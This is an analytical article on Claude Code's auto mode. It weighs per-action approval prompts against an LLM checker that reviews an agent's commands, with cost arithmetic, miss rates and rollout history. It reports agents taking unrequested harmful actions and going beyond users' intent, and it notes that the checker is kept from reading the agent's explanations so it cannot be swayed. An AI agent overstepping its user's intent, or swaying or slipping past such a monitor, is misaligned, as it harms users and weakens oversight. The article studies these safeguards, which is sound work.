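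Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, which answers one objection to the test. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. A language model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions that the safety system did not flag.

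### When a prompt protects too little

The threshold for acting unasked, 1 − a/(kc), depends on k, the share of mistakes that the user catches. If a prompt takes 5 seconds (a) and a mistake loses the user 30 minutes (c), the threshold is about 0.997 for someone who catches every mistake. For someone who catches 13.6 per cent, it is 1 − 5/(0.136 × 1,800), or about 0.98. At the 5 per cent that testers caught late in a session, it is about 0.94. The threshold falls because users who catch fewer mistakes give up less protection by not being asked, not because the agent is any safer.

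Prompts sometimes waste more time than they save. If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time and never asks for approval, its mistakes waste an average of 18 seconds per action. With prompts that take 5 seconds each and catch 13.6 per cent of mistakes, the average loss is 5 + 0.864 × 18, or about 20.6 seconds. A checker that stops 89 per cent of mistakes without involving the user reduces the loss to about 2 seconds. Even if each false alarm wasted a minute, a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would add only about a quarter of a second per action.

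The answer changes when a mistake could take far longer to fix. Suppose that recovering from the deletion of a company's live database would take 100 hours of work, or 360,000 seconds. Even with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the threshold is about 0.9999, so a prompt is worthwhile if at least one such action in about 10,000 is wrong. This supports Anthropic's advice that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who sees one such request a week may also read it more carefully than the fifty-first prompt of an afternoon.

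A better catch rate could also encourage people to hand more work to the agent. In the test, people allowed 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the checker's 116. If users of auto mode let the agent take eight times as many risky actions, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that doesn't measure how much work it does. The number of code changes is more relevant. Users of auto mode at companies that adopted it submit about 25 per cent more of them, which would offset only a small part of the checker's advantage.

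### Trusting the checker instead

A person who switches to auto mode no longer has to judge each command, but must decide whether to trust a second learned system. In the version described in Anthropic's engineering post, harmless actions such as reading a file and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. For most other actions, a language model checks the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first blocked.

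The checker is less reliable at catching mistakes from real work than at catching the planted commands. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the checker let 17 per cent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic concludes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

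The checker's misses are hard for users to notice, like the legitimate mail that a spam filter loses. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 11 per cent of those, a dangerous command gets through about once in every 9,000 commands, so a developer could work for weeks without seeing one.

Readable rules can still limit what the checker decides. In Claude Code, the user's permission rules apply before the checker does, so a developer can forbid a type of command outright. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules that would allow almost any command, since these would bypass the check. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a language-model reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

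According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), auto mode began in March 2026 as an option that administrators on Claude's Team plan had to enable. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the built-in starting mode on every plan. These changes make future usage data harder to interpret, because a session without manual approval may now mean only that the user kept the default, whereas in February it usually meant that someone had changed a setting.

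In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the new default to most Claude apps and said it had used its findings from Claude Code to improve the check across its products. But its published results apply only to Claude Code. Email may be harder to check because the command to send a message is the same whether or not the user wanted that person to receive it, so the checker has to infer what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in Claude Code, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.
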